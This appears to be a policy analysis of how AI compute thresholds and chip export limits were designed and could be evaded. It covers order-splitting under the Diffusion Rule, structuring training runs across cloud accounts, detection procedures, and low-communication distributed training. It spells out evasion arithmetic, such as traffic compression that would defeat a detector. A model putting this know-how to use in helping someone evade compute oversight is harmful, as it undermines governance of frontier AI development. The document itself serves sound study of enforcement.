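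For approved companies from the United States and its allies, the limits were shares of the company's own computing power. No more than 25% could be outside the allied group, and no more than 7% in any one country outside it. A US company also had to keep at least half in the United States. A US company with a million H100s could put at most 250,000 outside the allied group, including at most 70,000 in any one country, such as Malaysia. It would have needed at least four countries to use the full 25%. Because the limits rose with the company's total, every 100 chips it added allowed seven more in Malaysia. Chips owned by parents and subsidiaries counted toward the total, so a company could not avoid the limits by moving hardware within its corporate group. Twice a year, the company had to report its chips at each facility to the bureau.

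One condition addressed split training by barring approved companies from training the most advanced kind of model, "in whole or in part", outside the allied group without permission. The executive order had no similar rule. A company that ran a tenth of a training run in Malaysia without permission would have broken the condition even if its chips there were well within its allowance. To enforce the condition, officials would have needed to know what the chips were doing as well as where they were.

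The totals included only chips in the strictest band of the 2023 chip test, so 100,000 H20s would have added nothing to a country's total.

Harithas objects that the limits were less generous than they looked. On newer hardware, a country's allocation of about 50,000 H100s came to 21,987 of Nvidia's B200 chips or 13,192 of its GB300s. Most of this drop is intended, since a limit on total computing power allows fewer chips when each one is more powerful. But the GB300 figure implies nearly 60,000 TPP per chip, which is the inflated 4-bit rating. At the 8-bit rating, the country could have bought about 19,800 GB300s.

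His stronger complaint is about the effect on countries that had planned to build. Malaysia was on course to expand from 100 megawatts of data centres in 2023 to about 3.5 gigawatts in 2027. If each H100 needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and other equipment, the chips in Malaysia's basic allocation would have used about 70 megawatts, or 2% of the 2027 total. Approved foreign companies could have filled some of the rest, but Harithas expected the 7% cap to obstruct even Oracle, which had planned to invest $6.5 billion there. He also warned that such countries might work together to depend less on the United States.

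### Dividing orders among customers

Small orders needed no licence. A customer could receive up to 26.9 million TPP, or 1,699 H100s, in a calendar year if it certified that it had not already used up its allowance with other sellers. The seller had to send the bureau a copy of the certificate. These orders didn't count towards a country's total, because the bureau counted only licensed chips.

The number of chips that could enter a country in this way depended on how many customers there were:

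H100s without a licence = customers × calendar years × 1,699.

A single buyer that wants 16,990 H100s needs a licence, and the purchase uses up about a third of the country's allocation. If ten unrelated buyers order 1,699 each instead, they need no licence and use none of the allocation. If they do this every year from 2025 to 2027, they end up with 50,970 chips, which is more than the country's whole licensed allocation and just enough to reach 10^20 operations per second at 8 bits. Splitting orders by date has a similar effect, because a customer that buys in December and again in January can have 3,398 chips within weeks.

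The bureau had anticipated part of this. It defined the customer as the ultimate parent company, so subsidiaries had to share one allowance, and it excluded sales through distributors and transfers within a country. These safeguards would have stopped an honest corporate group from multiplying its allowance. They did much less about separately owned companies that put their chips in the same hall and rented them to the same user, or about shell companies that hid a common owner. The certificate did not require customers to state where they would install the chips. One provision also let a cloud company based in an allied country count a shipment against the allowance of the separate organisation that would operate the chips, so each new operator allowed it another 1,699 chips.

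Anthropic's *Comment on the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) called the exemption a smuggling risk. Anthropic, a US AI developer that competes with Chinese companies, strongly supported the rule as a whole but asked the government to lower the exemption's limit, noting that an order worth about $40 million could go ahead without review and without counting toward the country totals. As evidence of the risk, it described Chinese companies rapidly setting up shell companies in third countries.

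Its smuggling cases vary in how well they support the point. In one, a South Korean company sent 53,000 banned chips to China for $12 million, but that is about $226 a chip, far too cheap for data-centre AI processors. A more relevant case is in Singapore, where prosecutors alleged a $390 million scheme to supply the Chinese AI company DeepSeek with servers containing Nvidia chips. At Anthropic's price, $390 million would cover about ten customers' yearly allowances.

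Lowering the limit would have made splitting orders harder but would not have removed the incentive to do it. With an allowance of 170 H100s, a group would have needed ten times as many customers, and genuine small buyers such as universities would have faced more paperwork. The bureau could instead have counted small orders towards the country total without requiring a licence for them. Splitting an order would then have avoided a licence application but would not have let a group get around the country total. To spot a cluster built from many small orders, officials would also have needed to know where each customer installed its chips and who used them.

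### What became of the rules

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025. The bureau never finalized the reporting proposal it had written to carry out that order. AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in a database of AI policy documents, still described the proposal as unfinished in November 2024.

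The Diffusion Rule formally remained in place for longer. Companies were due to start complying with most of it on 15 May 2025, but that month the Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce it, according to The Standard's *US takes step to halt Nvidia AI chip shipments to Chinese firms*. Instead of applying the totals, the bureau expected sellers to check their customers more closely. Miller & Chevalier's *Trade Compliance Flash*, a law firm's bulletin, lists some of the warning signs in the bureau's new guidance, such as a buyer with no online presence or an address often associated with shell companies. These checks are sensible for a single sale, but they don't show a seller what other sellers have shipped to the same data centre.

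The decision not to enforce the Diffusion Rule also opened a gap unrelated to total computing power. Chris McGuire, a former State Department official, said that overseas subsidiaries of Chinese companies could now buy Nvidia's Blackwell chips without a licence. The Commerce Department later issued guidance that it would enforce licence requirements for companies headquartered in China, wherever they operated. When reports suggested that the department was returning to the earlier rule, it called that rule "burdensome, overreaching, and disastrous", according to Tom's Hardware's *US Commerce Department confirms harsh new AI export rules*. The government formally rescinded the Diffusion Rule only in November 2026, in the rule that adds up the computing power of linked data centres.

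## 2023 to 2026: splitting a training run across accounts and providers

A developer can train a large model by renting a cloud company's machines instead of owning chips. Limits on buying hardware don't apply to such a customer, and a report on a cluster's size doesn't show whose work runs on it. For billing, though, the cloud company records who is paying, how many chips they use and for how long. From 2023 onwards, researchers proposed using those records to enforce model thresholds. They also saw that a customer could evade the thresholds by dividing one training run among several accounts or cloud companies, so that no single record showed a large run. This is called compute structuring, after a term from banking.

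### Customer checks and the $10,000 deposit

In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, Egan and Heim (2023) proposed that US cloud companies check their largest customers much as banks do. A provider would verify the identity of any customer whose total computing operations were about to pass a threshold. It would also identify the beneficial owners, meaning the people who control the company or own at least a quarter of it, and report high-risk customers to the government. The threshold would start at roughly the amount of computing used for models such as GPT-4. Because providers bill by the chip-hour, they could keep a running total for each customer without looking at their code or data. Warnings would go off at, for example, 50% and 80% of the threshold, and a customer who reached it before being checked would lose access.

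Egan and Heim expected few borderline cases, since most customers use far less computing than the threshold or far more. That is probably true of honest customers, but a dishonest one has a reason to stay just below the threshold, as some bank customers have done for decades to avoid having their transactions reported.

US banks must report cash transactions of more than $10,000 in a day. Someone with $27,000 in cash can deposit $9,000 at each of three banks, and none of them has a transaction to report. Bank regulators call this structuring. According to Egan and Heim, US regulators did not enforce the requirement between 1972 and 1985. A $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston then led to a sharp increase in reports and more evasion by customers. Congress later made structuring itself a crime, so a depositor can be guilty even if the money was obtained legally.

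A limit on each cloud account has the same weakness as a limit on each deposit. But three deposits of $9,000 are worth $27,000 wherever they are, while a twentieth of a training run is worth very little until someone joins it to the rest. That requires moving data between the parts, which investigators can look for. However, US banks report to an established agency, the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network, and Egan and Heim found no equivalent for cloud computing. US financial institutions also spent an estimated $40.7 billion on preventing financial crime in 2022, although a scheme for a handful of very large computing customers should cost far less.

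Cloud companies have to compare records to catch a customer who uses several of them, and antitrust law may stop competitors from doing so. Egan and Heim took some encouragement from an earlier statement by US authorities that sharing information about cybersecurity threats was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. They also suggested private set intersection, a cryptographic technique that lets two companies find the customers they have in common without revealing the rest of their lists. It would not help if a developer used a different shell company with each provider. For such cases, Egan and Heim proposed government investigations and spot checks, which are realistic only while few customers buy computing on this scale.

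### What cloud companies can see

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) gives the fullest account of what providers could contribute. It draws on interviews with six commercial providers and a study of several providers' privacy policies. Providers already hold customers' names, payment details and IP addresses. Their billing systems record the type and number of chips and the hours of use, and their maintenance systems record power consumption and network traffic. Some providers also log how busy each chip is. Providers don't normally see the customer's code or training data.

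These records are enough for what Heim and colleagues call compute accounting, which means estimating a customer's total operations from the chips rented and the hours of use. A customer who runs 10,000 H100s for 30 days at 40% utilisation performs about 10^25 FLOP. The customer may have used that compute for one training run, fifty small ones or answering users' questions, so the figure is an upper limit on the compute used for any one job.

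Providers that record only total operations would miss sequential structuring, in which a customer trains for a while at one provider, saves the partly trained model and continues at the next. Suppose a run needs 10^26 FLOP and takes 90 days, and the customer spends nine days with each of ten providers. Each provider records 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of the threshold. Each also records a speed of about 1.3 × 10^19 FLOP/s, which would reach 10^26 FLOP if sustained for 90 days. This is why Heim and colleagues recommend recording speed as well as total operations.

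Measuring speed does not help with parallel structuring, in which ten providers each run a tenth of the job at the same time, because each records only a tenth of the speed. However, the parallel parts have to exchange updates throughout the run, while sequential parts only have to pass on the model each time the job moves. Sequential structuring is also easier for the developer, because each provider supplies a complete fast cluster and the training itself hardly changes.

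Heim and colleagues argue that a well-chosen threshold would deter both. If the threshold is just above the computing used to train today's largest models, and the next generation needs ten times as much, a developer would have to find more than ten providers with enough capacity and use all of them unnoticed. The arithmetic is right for a model that far above the threshold, but a model needing 2 × 10^26 FLOP would take only three parts to stay under a threshold of 10^26. Heim and colleagues also count providers when they should count accounts, because one provider can unknowingly host several parts under different names.

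### Seferis and Fist's method

Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, turned these ideas into a procedure. Besides sequential and parallel structuring, they consider customers who disguise training as some other kind of work. They start from five assumptions:

1. Fewer than ten cloud companies can host the training of a frontier model, meaning one of the most advanced of its time.
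2. Those companies can record the operations, network speed, memory use and internet traffic of each job without reading the customer's data.
3. They know who their customers are.
4. They report large jobs to each other or to a central regulator, perhaps with code numbers in place of names.
5. A developer wants to finish a model within about 18 months. If evasion stretches the work to three years or more, Seferis and Fist count the method as a success, because the rest of the field will have moved on.

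The procedure has two stages. In the first, the provider sorts jobs into "training", "potentially training" and "non-training". If the customer declares a job as training, the provider classes it as training. For any other job, the provider compares total operations, operations per second and the network speed between servers with three thresholds. A job that reaches all three counts as "training", a job that reaches one or two as "potentially training", and a job that reaches none as "non-training". The threshold for total operations has to be far below the legal one because the aim is to find fragments of a larger training run. For a legal threshold of 10^26 operations, Seferis and Fist suggest 10^24.

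The second stage adds up one customer's jobs that might be training, over every possible period between the start of the earliest and the end of the latest. (The published steps mention only jobs marked "potentially training", but Seferis and Fist must mean to include those marked "training" too.) This stage adds sequential jobs into one sum whether or not data passed between them, but adds parallel jobs together only if they exchange more than a set amount of data. A further sum combines sequential and parallel jobs. If any sum reaches 10^26 operations, or its average speed is too high, an inspector examines the customer.

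Seferis and Fist explain how to choose the speed and data limits but don't give numbers for them. The speed limit should be low enough that training a frontier model below it would take three or four years. Spreading 10^26 FLOP over three years gives about 1.06 × 10^18 FLOP/s. The data limit should be the size of the model multiplied by the number of updates, then reduced by a few orders of magnitude. The earlier example of a 200-gigabyte model and 100,000 steps gives 20 petabytes, and a thousandth of that is 20 terabytes.

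Take a customer who divides a run of 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP into twenty equal jobs. At 40% utilisation, 10,000 H100s can do the work in 351 days, either one job at a time or all twenty together:

| | One after another | All at once |
|---|---|---|
| H100s per job | 10,000 | 500 |
| Length of each job | 17.5 days | 351 days |
| Operations per job | 6 × 10^24 | 6 × 10^24 |
| Speed of each job, FLOP/s | 4 × 10^18 | 2 × 10^17 |
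| Operations in all twenty jobs | 1.2 × 10^26 | 1.2 × 10^26 |

Each job uses 6% of the legal threshold, so a provider following Egan and Heim's scheme would not get even the 50% warning. But every job exceeds 10^24, so the first stage detects them all.

If the jobs run one after another, their total passes 10^26 during the seventeenth, about 292 days in. That is late, unless the customer has booked the remaining jobs in advance and the provider can count them. But the first job already runs at almost four times the speed limit, so an inspector could visit within days.

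If the twenty jobs run at the same time, each runs at about a fifth of the speed limit and attracts no attention by itself. The second stage adds them together only if they exchange more than 20 terabytes of data. The total is then 1.2 × 10^26 operations, which triggers an inspection. Otherwise, the second stage treats the jobs as unrelated and none is inspected.

### How feasible is "likely feasible"?

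Seferis and Fist go through the ways a customer might split a run and reason that their procedure would catch each one, given the five assumptions. They did not test it on real or simulated jobs. Their reasoning is convincing for a customer who moves between providers under one identity, as long as the providers share records, because catching that customer only requires adding up their chip-hours.

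They underestimate the problem of false alarms. They accept some unnecessary inspections to avoid missing anything, and they expect few because so few companies can afford frontier training. But a speed limit of 1.06 × 10^18 FLOP/s is equivalent to about 2,700 H100s at 40% utilisation. At $25,000 a chip, that is about $67 million of hardware, roughly a seventy-fifth of what xAI had in one place by March 2025. Many companies presumably use that much by now just to answer their users' questions. A higher limit would spare them inspections, but it would also let a developer who stays below the limit to avoid attention finish training sooner.

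A provider could avoid most of those inspections if it could tell training from other work, and recent experiments have tested whether this is possible. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) used routine chip readings such as power draw and temperature. Their software was right about 98.2% of the time overall, but only 43% to 87% of the time on the hardest disguised jobs. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) reached 97% by measuring the power draw of a single chip. These are good results, but they come from small machines, and Rahman and Tajdari used at most eight chips per server. Heim and colleagues had warned that even a 5% error rate might be too high if each error meant reporting an innocent customer to a regulator.

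Rahman and Tajdari write that Seferis and Fist's defence fails if customers can disguise training. That seems too strong, because the defence's first stage relies on quantities such as chip-hours, which adding fake activity to a job can only increase. Successful disguise would mainly give inspectors more jobs to examine. Neither experiment tested the harder step of recognising that two jobs at different companies belong to the same run.

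That step requires shared records, which the fourth assumption takes for granted. Seferis and Fist say that such reporting exists only in part and that the main obstacle is political, because the United States, the EU and China would all have to take part. In *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) judged that detecting parallel structuring would be "challenging" without such reporting, and that work on customer checks and monitoring was moving too slowly. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (April 2026), a review of enforcement methods, repeated the judgement about detection. The third assumption, that providers know who their customers are, also went beyond what the US government had proposed. According to Heim and colleagues, the Commerce Department proposed in early 2024 that US providers verify the identity of foreign customers only.

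The first assumption also has a weakness. Perhaps fewer than ten companies can host a whole frontier run, but in the parallel example no provider has to. Each part needs 500 H100s, worth about $12.5 million, which much smaller companies can supply. A reporting system limited to the largest providers could miss every part, so the duty to report has to cover any company able to host one.

Seferis and Fist note that the method fails if parallel jobs can train while exchanging almost no data, for example when a developer trains components of a model independently and combines them at the end. They thought the experiments of the time were generally far too small to show that this would work at the frontier. They also pointed out that a 500-fold cut in traffic, already achieved on small models, would still be detectable. In the example above, it leaves 40 terabytes, twice the limit. A 2,000-fold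 cut would leave 10 terabytes, and the jobs would pass as unrelated. About one more round of improvement in low-communication training would therefore defeat the method, unless the regulator lowers the limit and accepts more false alarms from customers who move large files for ordinary reasons.

### Separate customers and private hardware

The second stage adds up each customer's jobs separately, so if twenty separately owned companies each run one job, it produces twenty small totals, however much data the jobs exchange. A regulator with everyone's records could fix this for parallel jobs by adding together all those that exchange a lot of data, regardless of who pays for them. The regulator would end up investigating some honest partnerships, but the fix looks workable.

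Sequential jobs are harder to connect because only a saved copy of the model has to move between one job and the next. In the running example that copy is 200 gigabytes, or perhaps a terabyte or more with the extra data needed to resume training, and companies move files of that size every day. The procedure can add up sequential jobs because it assumes that they share a customer. Without a common identity, it has almost no basis for linking them. For sequential structuring, finding out who owns a company therefore matters more than monitoring its traffic. The remedies are those used in banking: checks on beneficial owners, penalties for splitting and rewards for whistleblowers.

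Developers who own their hardware create a different gap, because no independent company keeps records of what they do. Some of the largest, such as Google, build their own data centres, and others have close financial ties to their providers. Heim and colleagues warn that a developer and a provider with the same interests might agree to submit false reports. They suggest whistleblower schemes, direct inspections and rules to keep the two sides independent. These measures depend on the government knowing about the site. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) examines a developer whose clusters are each too small to report.

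For known sites, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes another form of compute accounting, in which the operator has to explain what its chips were used for. A site passes if its unexplained chip-hours are too few for a forbidden training run. A site with 10,000 H100s has 87.6 million chip-hours a year, and a run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 70 million at 40% utilisation. An operator who accounts for 80% of the hours leaves 17.5 million unexplained, so the site passes with about a quarter of the hours needed for the run. About four such sites would have enough between them. An owner could therefore evade site-by-site accounting by splitting a run across sites, as with any other threshold, so an inspector would need to add up the unexplained hours at all the sites under one owner.

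An outside meter would reduce the need to trust the operator's account. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, looked for the rhythm of training steps in a whole facility's power consumption. In simulations, their method detected at least 96% of training runs when the operator made no attempt to hide them, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. It has not been tested on a real data centre. It would also show only that a site was training a model, so an inspector would still have to establish whether a second site was training the same one.

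### Does a published threshold help evaders?

Dean Ball, who writes on AI policy, argues that thresholds of this kind are self-defeating. In *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*, an essay in his newsletter Hyperdimensional, he says a customer-check rule with a computing threshold gives anyone who wants to avoid it "precise instructions for how to do so". They can divide the training run into "sufficiently small chunks", perhaps three or four and perhaps millions, and stay below the threshold at each facility. The essay dates from autumn 2024, since it mentions the veto of California's SB 1047 that September and describes a piece on OpenAI's new o1 models as a few weeks old.

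*Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare*, an article in the AI news publication Transformer, addresses the same worry as Ball's essay but takes the opposite view, without naming him. Kryś and colleagues cited it in July 2025 as an article from that year, so it came out some months after his essay. Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz told Transformer that only about a dozen companies own enough data-centre capacity to train a frontier model, even across several sites. According to the article, governments could track those companies' chip purchases. Cloud companies already know which customers rent a lot of computing power, and an information-sharing programme would expose anyone who split a run across several of them. Secret construction is also unlikely, because the buildings and the work of laying fibre-optic cable between them would be conspicuous.

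Ball is right about any rule that looks at each facility or account separately. A threshold of 10^26 FLOP per account would let through all twenty jobs in the example. But keeping the threshold secret would not fix such a rule, because honest companies have to know it to comply. Banks and their customers also know the $10,000 figure. Knowing a threshold is much less useful for evading it when the authorities add the parts together and punish the splitting itself.

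Ball wrote that nobody knew how many sites could share a training run or whether different companies could own them, and he wasn't greatly worried about the leading developers. Some of that uncertainty has gone. Kryś and colleagues report that OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 across several data centres, and that contributors on different continents have jointly trained models with about 10 billion parameters. The realistic danger is at the low end of Ball's range, where a run is split into three or four chunks. His extreme case, training spread over millions of small machines, still looks remote for frontier models. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?*, from December 2025, finds that training over the internet is growing about 20-fold a year and is technically feasible at frontier scale, but that the groups doing it are unlikely to match a frontier developer's computing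 power this decade.

Transformer's argument is strongest for frontier training runs, which use too many chips to hide. It is weaker for a legal threshold that stays fixed as the frontier advances. A run of 10^26 FLOP takes 10,000 H100s about ten months, and xAI had twenty times that many chips in March 2025. Surely more companies can rent 10,000 H100s than the dozen that can train a frontier model, so a regulator who watches only that dozen will miss other companies capable of a 10^26 FLOP run.

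Much of the article also describes what governments could do. The US proposals to collect totals from chip owners lapsed or went unenforced in 2025, and studies that year still only recommended that cloud companies share records with each other. Developers also don't always have to lay new cable to connect distant sites. Kryś and colleagues note that the United States has vast amounts of unused underground fibre that large companies could use.

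Transformer names reinforcement learning as the development most likely to undermine its conclusion. In this training, the model makes many attempts at a task, software scores them, and the developer updates the model only occasionally. Kryś and colleagues write that the model may run a thousand times for each update. The machines that make the attempts can send back only text and scores, which are tiny compared with a full set of updates, and each machine's activity looks like ordinary use of a finished model. Seferis and Fist derive their data limit from the size of the model and the number of updates, so the traffic from these machines would fall far below it. Developers now train most reasoning models with reinforcement learning. For such a run, the second stage might count the central job that updates the model and leave out the rented machines that did much of the computing.

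## 2023 to 2026: training over slow connections between sites

When a training run is split across sites, the sites must exchange data to keep their copies of the model synchronised, and this traffic is one of the few signs that they are working on the same job. Since 2023, researchers have cut the traffic by a factor of thousands. By March 2026, a changing group of participants had used the new methods to train a 72-billion-parameter model over ordinary internet connections. Large AI companies have mostly relied instead on fibre-optic cable that can carry far more data between their biggest sites.

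### From local SGD to DiLoCo

Most AI models learn by some form of stochastic gradient descent (SGD), in which the chips adjust the parameters slightly after each small batch of data. Data-parallel training shares these adjustments at every step. In local SGD, each site trains its own copy of the model for a set number of steps, usually written H, before the sites average their copies. If H is 100, the sites exchange data a hundredth as often.

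In *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, Douillard, Rush and colleagues (2026) trace the idea to a paper from 1993. Its weakness is that the copies drift apart between exchanges because each learns from different data. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* compares training to a walk downhill, in which two copies may descend parallel valleys and their average may land on the hill between them.

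DiLoCo, short for Distributed Low-Communication, adapted local SGD to language models. Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, kept the usual training method within each site and changed how the sites combine their results:

1. Every site starts a round with the same parameters, θ.
2. Site m trains its copy for H steps and ends up with θₘ.
3. It calculates its total change, Δₘ = θ − θₘ, and shares it.
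4. The sites average the changes: Δ = (Δ₁ + … + Δ_M) ÷ M, where M is the number of sites.
5. An "outer" optimiser uses Δ to update θ, and the next round begins.

Plain local SGD subtracts Δ in the last step. DiLoCo adds momentum, which carries some of the movement from earlier rounds into the current one. If a parameter starts a round at 1.00 and two sites move it to 0.90 and 0.94, averaging alone would set it to 0.92. If earlier rounds also lowered the parameter, momentum tends to push it below 0.92.

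In the main experiment, eight workers trained a model with 150 million parameters and exchanged changes every 500 steps. The model reached a perplexity of 15.02, compared with 15.30 for conventional training with the same computing and data. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text, so lower is better. *OpenDiLoCo* (2024) repeated the experiment at the same model size and found nearly equal perplexities, 13.73 compared with 13.68 for conventional training, again with 500 times less communication.

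These models were tiny. Using 64 workers instead of eight took eight times as much computing but improved perplexity only from 15.02 to 14.96, which should worry anyone who hopes to use many small sites.

### Streaming and Decoupled DiLoCo

In the original DiLoCo, the line between two sites is idle for most of a round, then carries changes to the whole model while the chips wait. *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* (Douillard, Donchev and colleagues, 2025) reduced this problem in three ways. The sites exchange a few layers of the model at a time, which lowers the peak load on the line. They continue training while the data travels, and they send each number in only 4 bits.

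They tested the combination on a 1-billion-parameter model and two sites that exchanged each layer every 100 steps. Over 25 billion training tokens, traffic fell from 441 terabytes to 1.1, and the peak load was an eighth of the original DiLoCo's. They estimate that conventional training on 250 billion tokens would take 1,097 hours over a 1-gigabit-per-second connection, while their method would take under nine. The finished models were about equally good.

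The techniques may not work separately. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) tested overlapping training and communication by itself, on models with 1.5 billion parameters. Both runs with a delay of five steps diverged, meaning the model's errors grew instead of shrinking. Exchanging the model in pieces seems to make late updates safe.

Streaming DiLoCo still required all sites to keep the same pace, so one slow or broken site could hold up the rest. Google's Decoupled DiLoCo, published in April 2026, removes this requirement. A central synchroniser collects pieces of the model from whichever sites are ready, waits briefly for slower ones, and gives more weight to sites that have processed more data. A site that fails can catch up later without stopping the others.

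Douillard, Rush and colleagues simulated a system of 1.2 million chips, each failing about once a year, so that a chip failed every 26 seconds. With the chips divided into eight groups, the system spent 88% of its time on useful work. A conventional system that could carry on without failed chips managed 58%. Google's announcement, *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026), gives 27% for conventional training, but this matches the paper's figure for a system that cannot adapt to failures, so the 58% is the fairer comparison.

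With eight groups, the models were about as good as conventionally trained ones at up to 9 billion parameters. Quality fell slightly with 16 groups. Google also trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four US regions over connections of 2 to 5 gigabits per second (Gbit/s), more than 20 times faster than with conventional synchronisation.

This flexibility makes clusters harder to count. Sites can use different generations of chips, and an operator can add or remove sites during a run. In one experiment, the number of groups rose from four to 16 for part of the run, which cut the training time by 38%. An official who counted the chips while four groups were active would have recorded a quarter of the total eventually used.

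### What a slow line can carry

Take a model with 160 billion parameters. At 16 bits, or two bytes, per parameter, a full update is 320 gigabytes. Compressed 150-fold, it is about 2.1 gigabytes, which takes 2 minutes 51 seconds to send over a connection of 100 megabits per second (Mbit/s), a common speed for home internet. Over 100,000 training steps, the time spent sending updates would be:

| Exchange | Data per update | Time per update | Total over 100,000 steps |
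|---|---|---|---|
| Every step, uncompressed | 320 GB | 7.1 hours | 81 years |
| Every 100 steps, uncompressed | 320 GB | 7.1 hours | 296 days |
| Every 100 steps, compressed 150-fold | 2.1 GB | 2 min 51 s | 2 days |

If each step takes ten seconds, 100 steps take nearly 17 minutes. A compressed update could travel in the background during that time without delaying the chips.

Faster lines make compression less important. *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (Charles, Teston and colleagues, 2025) simulated the bandwidth that a 405-billion-parameter model would need between sites. Conventional training needed about 324 Gbit/s to keep the chips busy 95% of the time. DiLoCo, with an exchange every 100 steps, needed about 34 Gbit/s, well below the 100 Gbit/s threshold for connected machines in the 2023 US executive order. Douillard reports a larger reduction,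 from 198 to 0.84 Gbit/s, in a simulation of eight data centres.

### How much quality is lost as sites multiply

Bandwidth is only part of the cost, because averaging copies that have drifted apart can produce a worse model. Charles and colleagues measured this by training models of different sizes with conventional methods and with DiLoCo, using the same amount of data for both. They compared the loss, the prediction error that training tries to reduce. The table shows how much higher or lower it was with DiLoCo:

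| Parameters | 2 sites | 4 sites | 8 sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 million | +0.7% | +2.0% | +3.9% |
| 550 million | +0.2% | +0.7% | +1.7% |
| 2.4 billion | −0.1% | +0.3% | +1.1% |
| 4 billion | −0.18% | +0.18% | – |
| 10 billion | −0.19% | +0.29% | – |

Using more sites made the result worse, but this effect mostly shrank as models grew. With two sites, DiLoCo did slightly better than conventional training for models with 2.4 billion parameters or more. Larger models also tolerated longer gaps between exchanges.

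These small percentage differences in loss correspond to much larger differences in computing, because loss falls very slowly as developers use more computing for training. In the formula that Charles and colleagues fitted to conventional training, loss is proportional to N^−0.0953, where N is the number of parameters. Because they increased the training data in proportion to the model's size, computing grew with the square of N. On that basis, a developer using conventional training would get a 1.1% higher loss with about a fifth less computing. The 0.29% penalty for four sites at 10 billion parameters corresponds to about 6% less computing.

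The results for four sites are also a reason to be cautious about extrapolating. According to the fitted curves, training across four sites should have slightly outperformed conventional training at 10 billion parameters. It did slightly worse, and the penalty was larger than at 4 billion, possibly because Charles and colleagues predicted the settings for the two largest model sizes instead of tuning them by experiment. Even so, the data are not enough to conclude that the penalty vanishes in very large models, or that results for eight sites hold for hundreds. The loss of efficiency with many sites would account for much of the disadvantage of staying below a cluster threshold.

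### Two models trained over the internet

Two training runs provide the main evidence from outside the large companies. *INTELLECT-1 Technical Report* (Jaghouar, Ong and colleagues, 2024) describes a 10-billion-parameter model trained across three continents. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a 72.7-billion-parameter model whose training was the largest collaborative run of its kind when the paper was published in March 2026.

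| | INTELLECT-1 | Covenant-72B |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, tokens | 1 trillion | 1.1 trillion |
| Training operations, FLOP | 6 × 10^22 | 4.8 × 10^23 |
| Most sites contributing at once | 14 | 20 |
| Chips per site | 8 H100s | 8 B200s or more |
| Steps between exchanges | 100 | 30 |
| Computing time between exchanges | 38 minutes | 20 minutes |
| Time for each exchange | 1 to 7 minutes | 70 seconds |

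The FLOP figures use the standard estimate of six operations per parameter per token.

INTELLECT-1 used DiLoCo and sent each number in 8 bits, over connections of 500 Mbit/s to 4 Gbit/s. The chips spent 96% of their time computing when all the sites were in the United States and 83% when they were on several continents. Lidin and colleagues report that the average exchange at full size took 8.3 minutes, slightly above the top of the range in the table. Connections sometimes slowed down for no apparent reason, so the software kept measuring them and looking for a route that avoided the slowest. When a new site joined, the others stopped for 30 to 60 minutes while it downloaded the current model.

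The finished model was weak. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, it scored 32.7%, where random guessing would score about 25%. Meta's 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 scored 41.7%, though Meta had trained it on twice as much data.

Covenant-72B did much better. It scored 67.1% on MMLU, compared with 65.6% for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2. It scored lower on HellaSwag, a test of common-sense reasoning, with 80.6% against 84.3%. The models were trained on different data, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of training over the internet, but it rules out any severe loss of quality.

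Its compression method, SparseLoCo, comes from *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining* (2025). Out of every 4,096 changes to the model, a site sends only the 64 largest, using 2 bits for each value and 12 for its position. The site adds whatever it leaves out to the next round's changes, so small changes accumulate until they are large enough to send. This carry-over seems to matter a great deal. When Douillard, Rush and colleagues sent all values in 2 bits in their own system, loss rose by 32%, whereas 4 bits raised it by only 0.09%.

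Lidin and colleagues describe the result as more than 146-fold compression. That figure is correct only if the uncompressed changes take up 32 bits each, because 4,096 × 32 bits is 146 times 64 × 14 bits. Compared with 16-bit changes, the compression is about 73-fold. An update for the 160-billion-parameter model would then be 4.4 gigabytes instead of 2.1, and take almost six minutes to send at 100 Mbit/s. Training would still be practical with an exchange every 100 steps.

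The reported 70 seconds is harder to explain. Lidin and colleagues assume that each site can upload at up to 110 Mbit/s and download at up to 500 Mbit/s. One compressed update is about 2 gigabytes, so uploading it would take nearly two and a half minutes, and downloading the other 19 updates would take about ten. Perhaps the limits applied to each chip, not each site. Even if each exchange took over 12 minutes, the chips would spend about 60% of their time computing, compared with the reported 94.5%.

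The compression matters for any rule that links jobs by their traffic. Exchanging 73-fold compressed updates every 30 steps cuts communication about 2,200-fold compared with sending 16-bit updates at every step. For a 200-gigabyte model and 100,000 steps, each site would send about 9 terabytes. Under Seferis and Fist's procedure with a limit of 20 terabytes, two such jobs could pass as unrelated. But each site in a group of 20 would download about 170 terabytes from the others. A regulator would be more likely to notice this by looking at each job's total traffic instead of the traffic between each pair of jobs.

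Covenant-72B was also easier to observe than its open membership suggests. Anyone with suitable hardware could join, and at least 70 participants contributed over the run. A blockchain coordinated them, and a validator scored their updates and chose which to use. But all the updates passed through storage at one company, Cloudflare, which was an obvious place for investigators to ask about the run. INTELLECT-1 had a public dashboard. Both projects show that training over the internet works, but because both teams wanted attention, the projects provide little evidence about whether a developer could keep such training secret.

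Reinforcement learning needs even less communication. *INTELLECT-2* (2025) describes using it to train a 32-billion-parameter model on a global network that anyone could join. This shows that the method can run on such a network, but the benefit is unclear. Kryś and colleagues report that later tests suggested the model performed worse than the one it started from, but they could not tell whether the dispersed training was responsible.

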